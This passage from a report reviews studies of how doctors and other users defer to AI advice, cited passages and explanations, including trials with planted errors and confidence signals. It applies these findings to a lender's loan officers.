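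People can read a document and still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants looked for other signs of quality, and some treated statistics as a mark of reliability. A loan officer might likewise trust a paragraph full of percentages, even if the percentages are for the wrong year.

### Doctors and cited sources

Chanda and colleagues tested cited evidence on 46 doctors working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctors first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with the passages cited for it. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

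The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Doctors adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. Both rates varied sharply with the doctor's opinion of the citations.

| Doctor's opinion of the citations | Adopted the model's right answer | Kept own right answer when the model was wrong |
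|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the model | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A cited passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors did not reliably notice when this happened.

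These figures come from few cases and don't prove that the citations caused the change. Doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so a doctor who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources more highly. Wrong answers with relevant passages may also have been harder to recognise as wrong. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or missing sources, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

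Paying attention to the citations was reasonable. On the questions that three doctors had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Following supported answers was a good policy on average, but it misled people in the few cases where the support was illusory.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but seemed to increase it among the doctors. An important difference is that Kim and colleagues linked to general web pages, which could contradict Theta, while the doctors saw passages the system had chosen when it composed its answer, with relevant sentences highlighted. A lender that wants its officers to find mistakes should therefore show them the policy itself, including the paragraph on self-employed applicants, and not just the lines the model selected.

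The study had no group that received answers without citations, and some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using the whole system than for citations themselves. In the United States, an exemption from device regulation is based on the assumption that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. But the doctors in this study had to assess every passage and still often accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported.

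### Clinical trials with right and wrong advice

Most trials with clinicians test the advice and not the reasons given for it. One of the clearest results comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The radiologists received no reasons for the suggestions, so the result concerns deference to advice alone.

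Language models can mislead trained doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using such models and checking their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

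That average understates the harm, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors did so. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it. Both groups received the same kind of recommendation, so the comparison shows the effect of wrong advice, not of explanations.

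Warnings about a model's accuracy can help doctors who use it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light. Three language models from different families rated each case, and their ratings were averaged. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

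The trial tested a confidence signal, much like the output of a hallucination detector, and gave doctors no reasons for the rating. It is good evidence that people can use such a signal when it is informative. However, the researchers planted clinically significant errors, which three other models may detect more easily than mistakes they would all make themselves. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

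Other trials gave doctors access to a model without planting errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, summarises three. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, published in 2025, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that a model improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of the three trials, which suggests that they rejected some of its good advice. None of the trials isolated the effect of explanations.

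Two other studies in the same summary did examine explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained many errors. Both results fit the pattern among lay readers, who agree more with an answer when it comes with an explanation, even when the answer is wrong.

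Results from settings closer to ordinary practice are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists overseeing the model caught most hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. Many hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, which cardiologists can check directly against the record.

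*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined doctors' notes from a trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. The result counts against wholesale copying, but doctors could still have accepted an occasional wrong suggestion without changing their notes much overall. This trial, too, tested a tool rather than its explanations.

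### From online experiments to regulated work

The percentages from online experiments should not be applied to a bank or a hospital. Researchers arrange for the model to be wrong in 40% or 50% of cases so that they can observe enough errors, but a lender would be unlikely to use a model with that error rate. Loan officers also work with the same system for months, and may learn where it fails or stop checking its answers because it is usually right. They know their field, answer to a manager, and have less time for some files than participants had for a trivia question.

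The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over if the effect also appears among professionals. Radiologists and doctors with special training have both deferred to wrong advice. Explanations have also increased agreement among professionals, though fewer clinical studies have tested this. The evidence that arguing both sides helps comes from one small experiment with high-school graduates, and the evidence for a large gain from explanations comes from one experiment with students.

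Online workers may be closer to Ms Novak than to her loan officer, because she too would read an explanation once, without training and without seeing how the model treats other people. But she has much more at stake, and she knows her own income, so she might notice a wrong figure that a stranger would miss. None of these experiments gave people an explanation of a decision about themselves or tested whether they would adapt to the decision or contest it.

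A lender can run its own experiment instead of extrapolating from other people's. It can mix files with planted errors into a set of old applications, show them to its officers in different formats, and count how many errors they catch with each. If officers caught 40% with one format and 60% with another, the lender would need about 100 flawed files per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because each officer's decisions tend to be similar. It should also include files in which the model is right, since officers who reject everything would catch every planted error.
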